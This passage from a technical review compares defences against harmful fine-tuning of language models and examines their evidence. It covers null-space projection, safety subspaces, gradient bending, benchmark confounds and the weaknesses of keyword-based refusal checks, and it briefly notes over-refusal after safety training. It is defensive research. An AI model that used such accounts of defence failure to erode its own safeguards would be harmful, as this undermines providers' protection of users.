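The freezing may also not be the main cause of the improvement. On the chat model, freezing only 1% of the entries gave a rate of 6.8%, about the same as freezing 10%. Safety may be extremely concentrated in the new coordinates, or the new coordinates may change how training moves the weights. AdamW scales the update to each coordinate separately, so a rotation affects the result even if the provider freezes nothing. A run at 0% would separate the two explanations, but the published tests start at 1%.

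#### Comparison with other defences

The next table gives the average attack success rate, followed by task accuracy, after training on harmless mathematics problems. WSR-Tune and SafeInstr trained all the weights, while AsFT used LoRA.

| Model | Ordinary full fine-tuning | SafeInstr | AsFT | WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.8 / 41.2 | 13.6 / 38.4 | 5.3 / 19.7 | 6.9 / 39.0 |
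| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.0 / 45.9 | 5.8 / 46.6 | 0.9 / 28.4 | 1.4 / 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.3 / 12.1 | 6.2 / 14.0 | 3.4 / 5.7 | 5.6 / 13.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.6 / 67.3 | 6.7 / 67.7 | 3.7 / 71.6 | 2.7 / 70.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 5.4 / 69.8 | 8.5 / 70.9 | 4.8 / 36.6 | 5.0 / 70.8 |

WSR-Tune best balances safety with performance on the customer's task. AsFT was slightly safer on four of the five models, but on all four it lost much of the task performance, unlike in its own paper's experiments. On Qwen and Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning damaged safety so little that there was hardly anything to prevent. These results don't show how well WSR-Tune preserves safety when the customer's file contains harmful examples.

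The new coordinates separate safety from the task only partly. With 10% of the entries frozen, Kim and colleagues used new examples to measure the share of the activations' squared size that lay in the protected directions. The share was 53% for safety prompts and 36% for mathematics problems, compared with 32% and 29% in the ordinary coordinates.

Computing the new coordinates took 9.5 minutes, and three passes over the mathematics data took 39 minutes. A LoRA version starts the adapter from the largest components of W and freezes 30% of the entries in each of its two factors. Because the update is a product of the factors, freezing these entries doesn't fix individual entries of W̃ exactly. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the LoRA version lowered the attack success rate from 25.9% with ordinary LoRA to 7.4%, and accuracy fell from 36.2% to 33.5%. It gave no benefit on news topics, where its attack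 success rate was 8.0%, compared with 7.5% for ordinary LoRA.

### What each method needs

| Method | Safety data | Unaligned checkpoint | Extra gradients per step | Type of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | None | Yes | None | LoRA |
| GuardSpace | A few hundred harmful prompts, used once | No | None | LoRA |
| SaLoRA | About 300 harmful prompts with safe answers | No | None | LoRA |
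| SafeGrad | 20 to 100 safety examples, used throughout each job | No | One | Tested with LoRA, but could work with either |
| SPF | As little as one example | No | A safety gradient to test for conflict | Could work with either |
| WSR-Tune | Harmful prompts with refusals, used once | No | None | Full, with a LoRA version |

GuardSpace and WSR-Tune suit a provider with many customers, because the provider can prepare the projector or the new coordinates once for each aligned model and reuse them. SaLoRA needs some preparation for every job, since its starting adapter depends on the customer's data. SafeGrad needs no preparation but requires much more computation during training.

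The choice between a fixed projector and SafeGrad also matters when customers write their own loss, because they can scale it. A fixed projector blocks the protected directions at any scale, but scaling the loss can make the update larger in the remaining directions, which increases the danger from prompts slightly outside the protected set. SafeGrad removes the conflicting part of the customer's gradient at any scale, but its calculation is reliable only for small steps.

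Springer and colleagues object that training can turn toward sensitive directions later in the job, and the methods also differ in how well they handle this. An exact null-space constraint holds at every step, so later changes in direction can't alter the model's response to the protected prompts. SafeGrad recomputes the safety gradient as the weights move. WSR-Tune selects the entries to freeze before customer training begins, so it could miss those that become important to safety only later.

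## Whether safety directions can be separated from task directions

The projection methods share an argument:

1. A model's refusals depend on relatively few directions.
2. The provider can find those directions before the customer's job begins.
3. The model can learn the customer's task without moving in them.
4. Therefore, protecting those directions preserves safety at little cost to the task.

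*LSSF* (2026) makes the third premise explicit. It treats a fine-tuning update as the sum of three parts, one that helps the task, one that reduces safety and a redundant remainder, and then adds the lost safety back. GuardSpace, by Zhang and colleagues, relies on the same premise. Other methods depend more on the second premise. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) finds its directions by comparing activations on harmful and harmless inputs, and *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) builds a projector from activations on harmful prompts. Both compute these once, on the aligned model, and keep them fixed during fine-tuning.

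Keeping it fixed works only if the directions that matter at the start of fine-tuning are the same ones that matter at the end. This premise is missing from the list.

### Whether refusals depend on few directions

Some directions affect refusals far more than others. The evidence includes the concentrated curvature that Guo and colleagues measured and experiments that change the weights directly. When Wang and colleagues moved the weights of Qwen3-8B along their harmful directions, the model became steadily less safe, and moving the weights along their safe direction made it steadily safer. Springer and colleagues cite earlier work in which deleting a chosen 3% of the weights made safety collapse, while deleting a random 3% hardly affected it.

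Springer and colleagues also estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers and found a few dominant eigenvalues in every module. The small sample weakens this evidence. If each answer supplies one gradient, 100 answers can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, which guarantees some of the concentration.

A small share of the directions in weight space can still be a large number. Springer and colleagues prove that if the error signals at a layer's output span only r dimensions, the Fisher matrix for a d by d weight matrix has rank at most rd. With r = 10 and d = 4096, that allows up to 40,960 directions, which is about 0.2% of the 16.8 million available but far more than the 32 that SaLoRA protects.

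### Whether the provider can find them beforehand

In Wang and colleagues' benign fine-tuning run, safety collapsed although the weights hardly moved along the safe direction. A projector that protected only that direction would have removed almost nothing from the update. The result also fits poorly with *LSSF*, which assumes that fine-tuning subtracts a safety component. But Wang and colleagues found their safe direction by giving an aligned model more safety training, and the original alignment training may have moved the weights along different directions.

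Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested two sets of directions. One came from V, as in Safe LoRA, and the other from the change produced by training the base model on safe BeaverTails answers. They ranked each matrix's output directions by how strongly the training had changed them, then kept the top k and projected later updates onto them.

One study fine-tuned two copies of each of five aligned Llama and Qwen models, which had 1 to 7 billion parameters. One copy was trained on 20,000 mathematics examples and the other on 4,000 harmful BeaverTails examples. The study then projected the finished updates and, as a control, repeated the projection with the same number of random directions.

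If updates along V's directions were safe, keeping only the part of a harmful update that lies in those directions should make a model less harmful than keeping a random part. The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions. Each cell gives the mathematics copy's accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, followed by the harmful copy's harmfulness on AdvBench, from 1 to 5.

| Model | Aligned | Whole update | Top quarter of V's directions | Random quarter |
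|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13 / 2.80 | 36 / 4.07 | 21 / 3.29 | 17 / 3.05 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47 / 1.55 | 61 / 2.09 | 53 / 1.80 | 50 / 1.65 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61 / 1.47 | 72 / 2.16 | 64 / 1.71 | 63 / 1.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74 / 1.30 | 81 / 2.12 | 74 / 1.56 | 75 / 1.40 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20 / 1.74 | 30 / 3.41 | 24 / 2.34 | 23 / 1.91 |

In all five models, V's top directions preserved more of the harm than random directions did. This weakens the reasoning behind Safe LoRA and AsFT, which both treat movement within V's directions as safe. It also makes it more likely that shrinking the update explains much of their benefit.

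The difference arose because V's top directions had more effect per unit of movement, not because they captured more of the updates' squared length. A given share of the directions kept about the same share of the squared length, whether the update was useful or harmful and whether the directions came from V or were chosen at random.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions help learning in general and aren't specific to safety. In the two smallest models, V's top directions roughly doubled both the gain in accuracy and the rise in harmfulness compared with random ones, which supports this conclusion well. In the three larger models, V's directions increased harmfulness much more than random ones did but barely changed accuracy. This might indicate some specificity to safety, but fine-tuning improved accuracy by only 7 to 11 points in those models, so a one-point difference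 is weak evidence.

The safety-trained models are a weaker test because the directions from their training may not represent safety very well. That training lowered Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official chat model scored 1.74.

### Whether tasks can avoid them

#### Removing directions from a mixed update

Ponkshe and colleagues next trained on a file with 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update inside the top directions. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together. Removing V's top directions lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. The exact trade-off is unclear because the published scores rise as the share of directions grows, as they would if the researchers had kept those directions instead of removing them.

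Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed across the projections, staying at about 61–62% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 64–65% for the 3B model. The 1.5B model refused only 3–4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, and the 3B model refused 5–6%. The lower harmfulness therefore didn't come from broken models or from models that refused everything. Projecting one layer at a time didn't separate safety from the task in any of the ten layers tested. The results also held for a Llama model that was trained for safety on pairs of better and worse answers.

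All these tests projected the update after training had finished. If a defence constrains training instead, the model may still be able to learn the task in another way, so the defence may reduce task performance less. The removal experiment is therefore better evidence about repairs after training than about GuardSpace or SafeGrad.

#### Comparing the main directions of different updates

Removing V's directions could fail simply because safety lies in other directions. So Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates with each other. For each update, they took the fewest output directions that accounted for a chosen share of its squared size. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold these directions for two updates, with k₁ and k₂ columns, the overlap is

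‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap between two sets of directions is 0 if they are orthogonal and 1 if one contains the other. For random sets in d dimensions, its expected value is max(k₁, k₂)/d, where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions in each set. Suppose a layer has ten output dimensions, and two updates each have two main directions. If they share one direction and the other two are orthogonal, the overlap is 0.5, compared with an expected 0.2 for random sets.

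Every pair of updates overlapped more than they would by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were never the pair that overlapped most, in any layer of any model. One would expect them to be if safety had its own directions, because alignment training and harmful training would both use those directions, in opposite ways. In the main comparison, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. When the researchers replaced alignment with their own safety training, the largest overlap was between the safety and mathematics updates.

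Another possible explanation for the high overlap between the mathematics and harmful updates is that both came from short fine-tuning runs on the same aligned model. Comparing updates from two unrelated harmless tasks would show how much overlap a shared starting point produces.

The measure also ranks directions by how far the weights moved, not by how much each movement affects safety. In the earlier two-weight example, an update could move mainly along y and still do nearly all its damage through a small change in x. Ponkshe and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence against using the largest directions of V as a safety subspace, but weaker evidence against using directions chosen from safety gradients or the Fisher matrix.

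#### The same test on activations

Finally, they compared activations on 5,000 mathematics prompts with those on two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The mathematics activations shared main directions with the harmful ones, sometimes more than the two harmful sets did with each other. The result was similar when they used activations from early tokens, or when they replaced the mathematics prompts with harmless prompts meant to test refusals.

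Two sets of activations can share their main direction and still be easy to tell apart. If harmless prompts give activations near (10, 1) and harmful ones near (10, −1), the overlap is about 0.96, but the sign of the second number separates them perfectly. The defence in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* gives extra weight to the difference between the two averages, which in this example lies entirely along the second number. GuardSpace instead protects every direction that harmful prompts use, including the shared one, so it would also restrict what the model could learn from harmless prompts.

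Ponkshe and colleagues accept that adding a direction to a model's activations can switch refusals on or off. They argue that this shows control over one model at one point in its training, but doesn't establish that there is a stable set of directions specific to safety. They tested only linear subspaces, so nonlinear methods might still separate safety from task behavior.

### Evidence that safety can be nearly orthogonal

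*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied the opposite problem of adding safety to a model without damaging its abilities. The team trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers and no general data. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LoRA lowered the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 18.3% to 0.45%, while the MMLU score fell from 54.5% to 53.5%. Full training lowered the success rate to 0.05%, but it also lowered the MMLU score to 9.3%. Models trained this way often refused harmless requests.

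To explain the difference, they took the eight strongest input directions of the safety update and the eight strongest of the original weights, and recorded the largest cosine between a direction from one set and a direction from the other. It was typically below 0.1 for LoRA updates and generally above 0.4 for full training. LoRA changed the weights more than full training did in most layers, so it didn't preserve the model's abilities by making smaller changes. Compared with full training, LoRA also changed the hidden states less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, which is what a provider would want from a safety update.

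A score below 0.1 is close to chance. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.016, and the largest cosine among all the pairs in a model with a couple of hundred weight matrices would be about 0.06. The LoRA result shows that the safety update overlapped little with the original model's main directions, but a random update would too. Adapters trained on finance and code had higher scores and damaged general performance more, which is better evidence that safety training is unusual in how little it overlaps with those directions.

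#### Whether the two papers measure the same thing

They don't, so their conclusions are less contradictory than their titles suggest.

| | Ponkshe and colleagues | Mou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compared | Alignment or safety updates with updates from later tasks | A safety update with the original model's weights |
| Side of each matrix | Output directions | Input directions |
| Training | Full | LoRA and full |
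| Score | Average squared overlap between main directions | Largest cosine between any two of eight directions |
| Practical question | Can a customer's task avoid the safety directions? | Can safety training avoid damaging existing abilities? |

The two scores could disagree even for the same pair of updates. Suppose each update has eight main directions, and the cosine between any direction in one and any direction in the other is 0.1. Mou and colleagues would report 0.1, which is low. Ponkshe and colleagues would report 0.08, which is about forty times the level expected by chance in 4,096 dimensions. If one cosine were 0.4 and the rest were zero, the first score would rise to 0.4 and the second would fall to 0.02.

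The comparison by Ponkshe and colleagues is more relevant to customer fine-tuning because the aligned model's refusals are already part of its original weights. Even if an extra safety adapter avoids those weights' main directions, a customer's update may not avoid the directions that refusals depend on. A direct test would train a safety adapter and several customer adapters from the same aligned model, then compare them on both sides of each matrix. Neither paper runs this test.

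### How training can bend into sensitive directions

Later updates may move the model along sensitive directions even if the first update avoids them all. Springer and colleagues show how this can happen when the gradient changes during fine-tuning.

Suppose only x affects safety, with a safety loss of 50x² and a limit of 0.5, while the customer's loss is

½(y − 1)² + ½x² − ½xy

Training starts at x = 0, y = 0. The gradient there is (0, −1), so the first step changes only y, and a provider checking for a conflict would find none. But the last term makes the best value of x depend on y. As y increases, the gradient starts pushing x upward too. With very small steps, where t is the learning rate times the number of steps, the path is:

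| t | y | x | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 0.182 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| 0.4 | 0.332 | 0.031 | 0.048 |
| 0.8 | 0.563 | 0.097 | 0.47 |
| 1.6 | 0.854 | 0.248 | 3.1 |

The safety loss is negligible at first but passes the limit soon after t = 0.8.

#### Where the fourth power comes from

Let g be the gradient of the customer's loss at w0, and let H be the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. Early in training,

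w(t) − w0 ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

If g has no component in the sensitive directions, the first term doesn't move the weights along them, but the second term can. That movement grows as t², and the safety loss depends on its square, so the loss grows as t⁴. If γ measures the component of Hg in the sensitive directions, weighted by their curvature, the predicted loss is about γ²t⁴/8.

In the example, γ is 5 and the prediction is 3.125t⁴, so doubling t should multiply the loss by 16. In the table, successive doublings multiply it by about 14, 12, 10 and 6.5, because the prediction holds only near the start.

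If the first gradient already points partly into the sensitive directions, safety loss starts growing as t², which is faster at first than fourth-power growth. The theory therefore explains how safety could collapse after a delay, but not why the damage would be worse than when the conflict is immediate.

#### What the result assumes

Springer and colleagues call the degradation inevitable, but it depends on several conditions:

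- Safety is sensitive mainly to a few directions, and the aligned model starts at or near its safest point.
- The first gradient almost entirely avoids those directions.
- The term Hg points into them strongly enough.
- Training follows the customer's gradient in very small steps, with smooth losses and no defence that changes the path.

Even a small violation of the second condition matters. In the example, if the first gradient had a component of 0.05 along x, first-order movement would contribute more than the bending until t = 0.2. There is already evidence that some jobs don't meet the condition, including the aligned task and harm gradients found in the safety-aware probing experiments. In Wang and colleagues' benign run, movement along the harmful directions was fastest early on and then slowed, whereas bending would make it start slowly and speed up. Their harmful directions aren't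 the Fisher directions in the theory, so this result doesn't refute the theory, but something other than bending may have caused the late collapse in that run.

The proof also has a gap, because it subtracts an error of order t³, which for small t can be larger than the t⁴ term the proof is meant to establish. For example, replacing the safety loss with 50(x − ¼y²)², which has the same curvature at the start but a safe valley that bends the same way as the path, lowers the loss at t = 0.8 from 0.47 to 0.016. An appendix to the paper allows the sensitive directions to rotate, but the result then requires the path's bending to be stronger than the rotation. The fourth-power law is best read as a prediction for cases that meet this condition.

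#### What the experiments tested

In their main experiment, Springer and colleagues tested whether an overlap score could predict harm. The score estimates ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the finished update and F is the Fisher matrix. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and scored harmfulness on AdvBench from 1 to 5. They didn't measure γ or check whether safety loss grows as t⁴.

With full fine-tuning, the score separated the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, except for a set of 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers had selected because they weaken safety. With LoRA, which many providers use, the score had no clear relationship to the damage. The score also rises with the size of the update, which may explain part of its success.

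The results don't support inevitability either. Llama's harmfulness was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or GSM8K.

A provider can estimate Hg without computing H by taking the customer's gradient at two nearby points and dividing the difference by the distance between them. Springer and colleagues say that the second-order calculation takes too much computation, but this estimate requires only one extra gradient. Estimating the sensitive directions takes more work, but a provider needs to do it only once for each aligned model. Measuring γ on real customer files therefore seems feasible and would be a better test of the theory.

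### Three replies

#### Recompute the directions

Springer and colleagues argue that projections must track the sensitive directions as they change. SafeGrad, the method in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), comes close to doing this by checking for a conflict at every step. In the first version of the bending example, with a learning rate of 0.1, SafeGrad would detect no conflict for the first two steps, and x would reach 0.005. From the third step, its projection would stop x from rising further, leaving the safety loss at about 0.001, well within the limit. So a first-order method can handle this kind of bending if the provider applies it often enough and its safety examples reveal the conflict.

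A fixed projector would also work in that version, because it would hold x at 0. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since it assumes training follows the customer's unmodified gradient. A fixed projector fails when the safe region bends. In the curved valley, holding x at 0 lets y reach 1, where the safety loss is 3.1. Methods that preserve a layer's outputs on harmful prompts, such as GuardSpace and the one in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem for prompts whose outputs they preserve exactly, but not for new ones.

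#### Change coordinates

WSR-Tune, by Kim and colleagues, freezes combinations of weights instead of single ones. This makes protection more selective, but if the task and the refusals require opposite movements along the same direction, they conflict in any coordinates. Even in WSR-Tune's coordinates, the protected directions carried a substantial share of the activations on mathematics problems. The ratio of the safety share to the mathematics share averaged 1.36 for the attention query and key matrices and 1.83 for one of the feed-forward matrices, so a provider might do better by protecting a larger fraction of some matrices than of others. WSR-Tune also computes its coordinates only once, so it doesn't address bending.

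#### Accept some overlap

A provider doesn't need complete separation. If the customer's loss curves equally in every direction, and a share c of the ideal update's squared length lies in the protected directions, blocking those directions loses a share c of the possible improvement, so a 10% overlap would lose 10%. In the bending example, holding x at 0 still gives the customer 75% of the improvement. Overlap above the chance level counts against the claim that protection doesn't reduce the customer's improvement, but the reduction may still be acceptable.

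When the customer and safety gradients conflict, the provider has to decide which one to change. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that they conflict in a large fraction of steps. Its method then picks one at random and removes the part that opposes the other. This treats the two objectives equally, but it doesn't protect safety at every step. With the earlier gradients, g = (2, −3) for the customer and s = (1, 2) for safety, trimming s and adding the result to g gives about (3.6, −1.9), and a small training step still raises the safety loss. Trimming g instead would lower it. A provider with a fixed safety limit should therefore always trim the customer's gradient, even though some customers' models will learn less from their data.

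## How the defences are tested and how long their protection lasts

A provider can't rank all the defences by their published harmful scores, because each research group tests under its own conditions. Many of the tests are also short, so they give little evidence of how a defence holds up over a longer fine-tuning job or a series of jobs.

### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked together

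Lisa shows the problem well because many groups use it as a baseline. The next table gives its harmful score after fine-tuning on SST2 sentiment data with 10% harmful examples. The first row comes from the *Lisa* paper, and the others come from *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) and *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026). All three groups trained for 20 epochs, tested on BeaverTails prompts and used a moderation model as the judge.

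| Experiment | Model | Examples | LoRA rank | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lisa* | Llama-2-7B | 5,000 | 8 | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| *Antidote* | Llama-2-7B | 5,000 | 256 | 79.0 | 64.8 |
| *Safety Anchor* | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 | 16 | 67.8 | 52.5 |
| *Safety Anchor* | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | 16 | 68.7 | 28.6 |

Lisa's scores range from 28.6 to 64.8 across papers, even on the same task with the same share of harmful data. Comparing its improvement over ordinary fine-tuning doesn't help much, because that ranges from 11 to 40 points. The papers use different starting models, safety training and training settings. Other papers also change the prompts and the judge. *RefusalGuard*, for example, uses AdvBench, DirectHarm4 and JailbreakBench.

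Hossain and colleagues built *SafeTuneBed* to try to fix this. They looked at 24 defences published within about a year and found that more than 60% were tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence used. Their toolkit provides seven customer datasets, each in a clean version and in versions with set proportions of BeaverTails examples. It stores the settings for every run in code so that other groups can repeat the run, and it applies the same safety and ability tests to every finished model.

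In one comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Lisa did worse than ordinary LoRA and Vaccine on clean data, with an attack success rate of up to 39%, against 12% to 25% for the other two. When 30% of the data was harmful, Lisa did best, and its rate on the Alpaca instructions was 18.6%, compared with 38.5% for both of the others. So even when defences are tested under identical conditions, their ranking depends on how harmful a file the provider expects. AsFT's lead over Safe LoRA likewise came entirely from the file with the most harmful data.

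The toolkit's attack success rate can miss harmful answers because it identifies refusals by keyword. The keywords include "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!", so an answer that gives full instructions and mentions that the act is illegal counts as a refusal. In the ability tests, general knowledge stayed at about 46% and conversation quality at about 7 out of 10 for nearly every model, but neither score measures whether a model learned the customer's task.

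### A model can look safe because it learned less

The most serious problem in comparing defences is that a method could pass every safety test by stopping the model from learning anything from the customer's data. When a defence blocks learning only partly, the effect is easy to miss.

Here is an invented example. Two defences, A and B, each have a penalty that the provider can make stronger or weaker. Each cell gives the harmful score and then task accuracy:

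| Penalty | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 / 60 | 6 / 62 |
| Medium | 17 / 66 | 9 / 66 |
| Weak | 24 / 70 | 16 / 70 |

Suppose A's inventors recommend the strong penalty and B's recommend the weak one. A paper that uses the recommended settings reports harmful scores of 10 for A and 16 for B, but A looks safer only because its setting teaches the model less. When both reach 70% accuracy, A scores 24 and B scores 16. B is also safer at 66%.

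A fair test trains the model with each defence at several strengths and compares the harmful scores at the same accuracy. It should also include ordinary fine-tuning with a low learning rate or fewer steps, to show whether the defence does better than training less.

The results in *Antidote* allow a rough version of this test, though Huang and colleagues didn't set out to run it. They trained on GSM8K mathematics problems, with 20% harmful data, at five learning rates. The middle column shows results at their default learning rate, and the last column shows each method's run closest to 14% accuracy.

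| Method | Learning rate 10⁻⁴ | Accuracy near 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.8 / 21.9 | 70.3 / 14.0 |
| Lisa | 73.2 / 21.9 | 64.4 / 13.6 |
| LDIFS | 68.5 / 6.1 | 78.5 / 14.1 |

At the default learning rate, LDIFS, the penalty on changes in internal features, has the lowest harmful score of the three, but the model had learned hardly any mathematics. At similar accuracy, LDIFS has the highest harmful score, while Lisa still scores about six points lower than ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison is imperfect because LDIFS needed a learning rate a thousand times higher than ordinary fine-tuning to reach 14% accuracy, and each figure comes from one run. Still, the nine-point fall at the default rate is not a reason to use LDIFS.

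In the same experiments, ordinary fine-tuning with no defence at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ had a harmful score of 52.8, lower than any defence at the default rate, but the model solved only 4.3% of the problems.

### Choosing models by capability

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should choose training settings as a customer would, by how well the model does the task, and only then measure safety. They trained four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. Four LoRA settings and five epochs gave 20 candidate models for each combination of model and dataset. They tested safety on 1,840 harmful prompts from several collections, using Llama Guard 3 to look for harmful content and a second judge to check whether the model complied with the request.

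Safe LoRA was the only defence in the study. For ordinary LoRA, they picked the most accurate candidate. For Safe LoRA, they picked both the most accurate one and the one with the fewest harmful answers. The table shows some of the results for the two 8-billion-parameter models, as the percentage of harmful answers followed by task accuracy:

| Model and task | Before | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA, least harmful | Safe LoRA, most accurate |
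|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mathematics | 5.1 / 45.9 | 6.9 / 68.5 | 2.5 / 49.7 | 3.2 / 67.8 |
| Llama, science | 5.1 / 48.1 | 3.6 / 74.1 | 3.3 / 67.7 | 6.7 / 69.9 |
| Qwen, mathematics | 6.8 / 44.4 | 7.0 / 76.8 | 5.1 / 71.0 | 5.9 / 81.6 |
| Qwen, science | 6.8 / 23.7 | 5.7 / 77.7 | 6.6 / 67.8 | 9.7 / 75.9 |

The results depend on which candidate the provider selects. In the first row, the safest Llama model had learned very little mathematics, while the most accurate one kept nearly all the improvement and scored less than a point higher on harm. In the second row, Safe LoRA looks slightly safer than ordinary LoRA if the provider picks the least harmful candidate, but it is less accurate and more harmful if the provider picks the candidate a customer would want.

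Safe LoRA's least harmful candidate was safer than ordinary LoRA in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and verifiable task. Its most accurate candidate was safer in 11, one of them by 0.02 points. Part of the drop from 15 to 11 comes from an uneven comparison, because picking the lowest of 20 harm scores favours Safe LoRA and the paper doesn't pick ordinary LoRA's least harmful candidate in the same way. Picking the most accurate candidate is fairer, though neither choice makes the two methods equally accurate.

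#### Broken answers and disagreeing judges

Two of the tasks, ARC and BoolQ, teach the model to answer with a single letter or word. Some models then answered the safety prompts that way too, and Llama Guard flagged many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. After training on ARC, Qwen3-4B had a harm rate of 48.7% with ordinary LoRA and about 5% with Safe LoRA. Much of this difference may come from Safe LoRA preserving the model's ability to write sentences, rather than from making its answers safer. The researchers recommend measuring perplexity (how unlikely a text looks to another language model) alongside harm, to catch broken answers.

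The choice of prompts can also reverse a result. After mathematics training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama became safer on the SORRY-Bench prompts but less safe on a set of BeaverTails prompts with clearly harmful intent. For the smallest Llama, the two judges' scores often moved in opposite directions during training, with harmful answers falling while compliance rose.

### Higher learning rates and longer jobs

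Customers often need a high learning rate or many epochs to get good results. Huang and colleagues varied both and found that Vaccine, RepNoise (another defence built into the original safety training), Lisa and LDIFS all became less effective. These are the GSM8K results for Lisa, with 20% harmful data:

| Epochs | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 55.4 | 54.8 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
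| Task accuracy | 4.5 | 4.5 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 24.4 |

Lisa lost most of its protection between 5 and 10 epochs, just as the model began to solve the problems. A test that stopped at 5 epochs would have shown a harmful score 24 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning. *Antibody* makes the related objection that defences a provider applies before the customer's job can't adapt to a long job or a high learning rate. LoRA and adaptive SAM also protected models less when Guo and colleagues raised the number of harmless examples from 100 to 5,000.

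Longer fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. In experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, harm generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended close to their starting level. The training data was harmless, so later epochs didn't keep reinforcing harmful answers, but the researchers don't know why safety recovered. A provider that tests only one training length may therefore get a misleading result.

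*Antidote* leaves the customer's training alone and removes weights afterwards. It scores each weight by its absolute size times the size of the input it multiplies, averaged over harmful examples. It then sets the top-scoring 20% of weights to zero by default, or 5% for GSM8K. On sentiment data, this lowered the mean harmful score across five harmful ratios from 73.5 to 60.9, and accuracy from 95.0% to 93.1%. On GSM8K, pruning was less sensitive to the learning rate than Lisa was. From the lowest rate to the highest, the harmful score rose from 53.5 to 68.8 with pruning and from 52.3 to 77.3 with Lisa. The pruned model still gave unsafe answers to most harmful prompts.

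It also isn't clear that the deleted weights are specifically harmful. In one comparison, choosing them with harmless data instead raised the mean harmful score by only 1.1 points. The pruned model also solved 16.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 21.9% without pruning, so its results have some of the same confound that *Antidote* reports in LDIFS.

### *Safety Anchor*

Lu and colleagues ran a longer test of 50 epochs, or roughly 1,560 updates at their batch size, on 1,000 sentiment examples, 10% of them harmful. The earlier defences exceeded a harmful score of 30 within 10 epochs, and some failed by the fifth. The method in *Safety Anchor* remained effective for all 50.

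#### Why the other constraints failed

To find out why, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on distance from the aligned weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance fell only from 0.90 to 0.88, but the harmful score rose from 8 to 73. Ordinary sentiment training moved the weights a distance of more than 2. A limit loose enough for the sentiment task would therefore have allowed the harmful training too.

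A penalty on the model's internal features gave a similar result. The average change in the features stayed near 35 while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59.

Lu and colleagues also restricted harmful training to one randomly chosen input direction in each weight matrix. The training succeeded in all eight trials, with harmful scores above 65, and the resulting updates were almost at right angles to one another. They conclude that harmful directions are everywhere, so blocking a few of them can't work.

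That conclusion is fair for defences that block a few directions in the weights, but it doesn't rule out the null-space methods. Training along a random input direction can change the model's answers to harmful prompts because that direction nearly always overlaps with the activations from those prompts. GuardSpace removes this overlap from every update, whatever its direction. The near-right angles are weak evidence too, because any two updates built from random input directions would have them, even if both changed the model's answers in the same way.

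#### Fixing the last hidden state

The last layer scores each token using a feature vector called the final hidden state, h. If the weights it uses to score tokens are frozen and h stays the same, the next-token probabilities also stay the same, however much the earlier layers have changed.

The method, called Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), uses this fact. The provider picks K harmful prompts as anchors, runs the aligned model on them once and stores h at the end of each prompt. During the customer's job it minimizes

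L(w; D) + (λ/K) Σₖ ‖h_w(xₖ) − h_w0(xₖ)‖²

with K = 8 and λ = 50. LDIFS also penalizes changes in features, but in several layers and on the customer's inputs.

In the earlier two-token example, the refusal token's score was 2.94 higher than the compliant token's. If the difference between the two tokens' weight vectors has length 1.5, moving h by a distance δ can close that gap by at most 1.5δ. The compliant token's score therefore can't match the refusal token's until h has moved by at least 2.94/1.5 = 1.96, so any smaller movement is safe.

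The constraint's effect depends heavily on which layer it is applied to. Lu and colleagues measured a harmful score of 76.8 with the constraint at layer 2 of 32, 55.9 at layer 30, and 5.8 at the last layer. They attribute this to later layers learning to undo the constraint.

#### Results and open questions

The main comparison used 20 epochs on sentiment, news topics, mathematics and general instructions, with 10% harmful data. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B:

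| Method | Harmful score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Vaccine | 62.5 | 73.3 |
| Booster | 62.3 | 73.7 |
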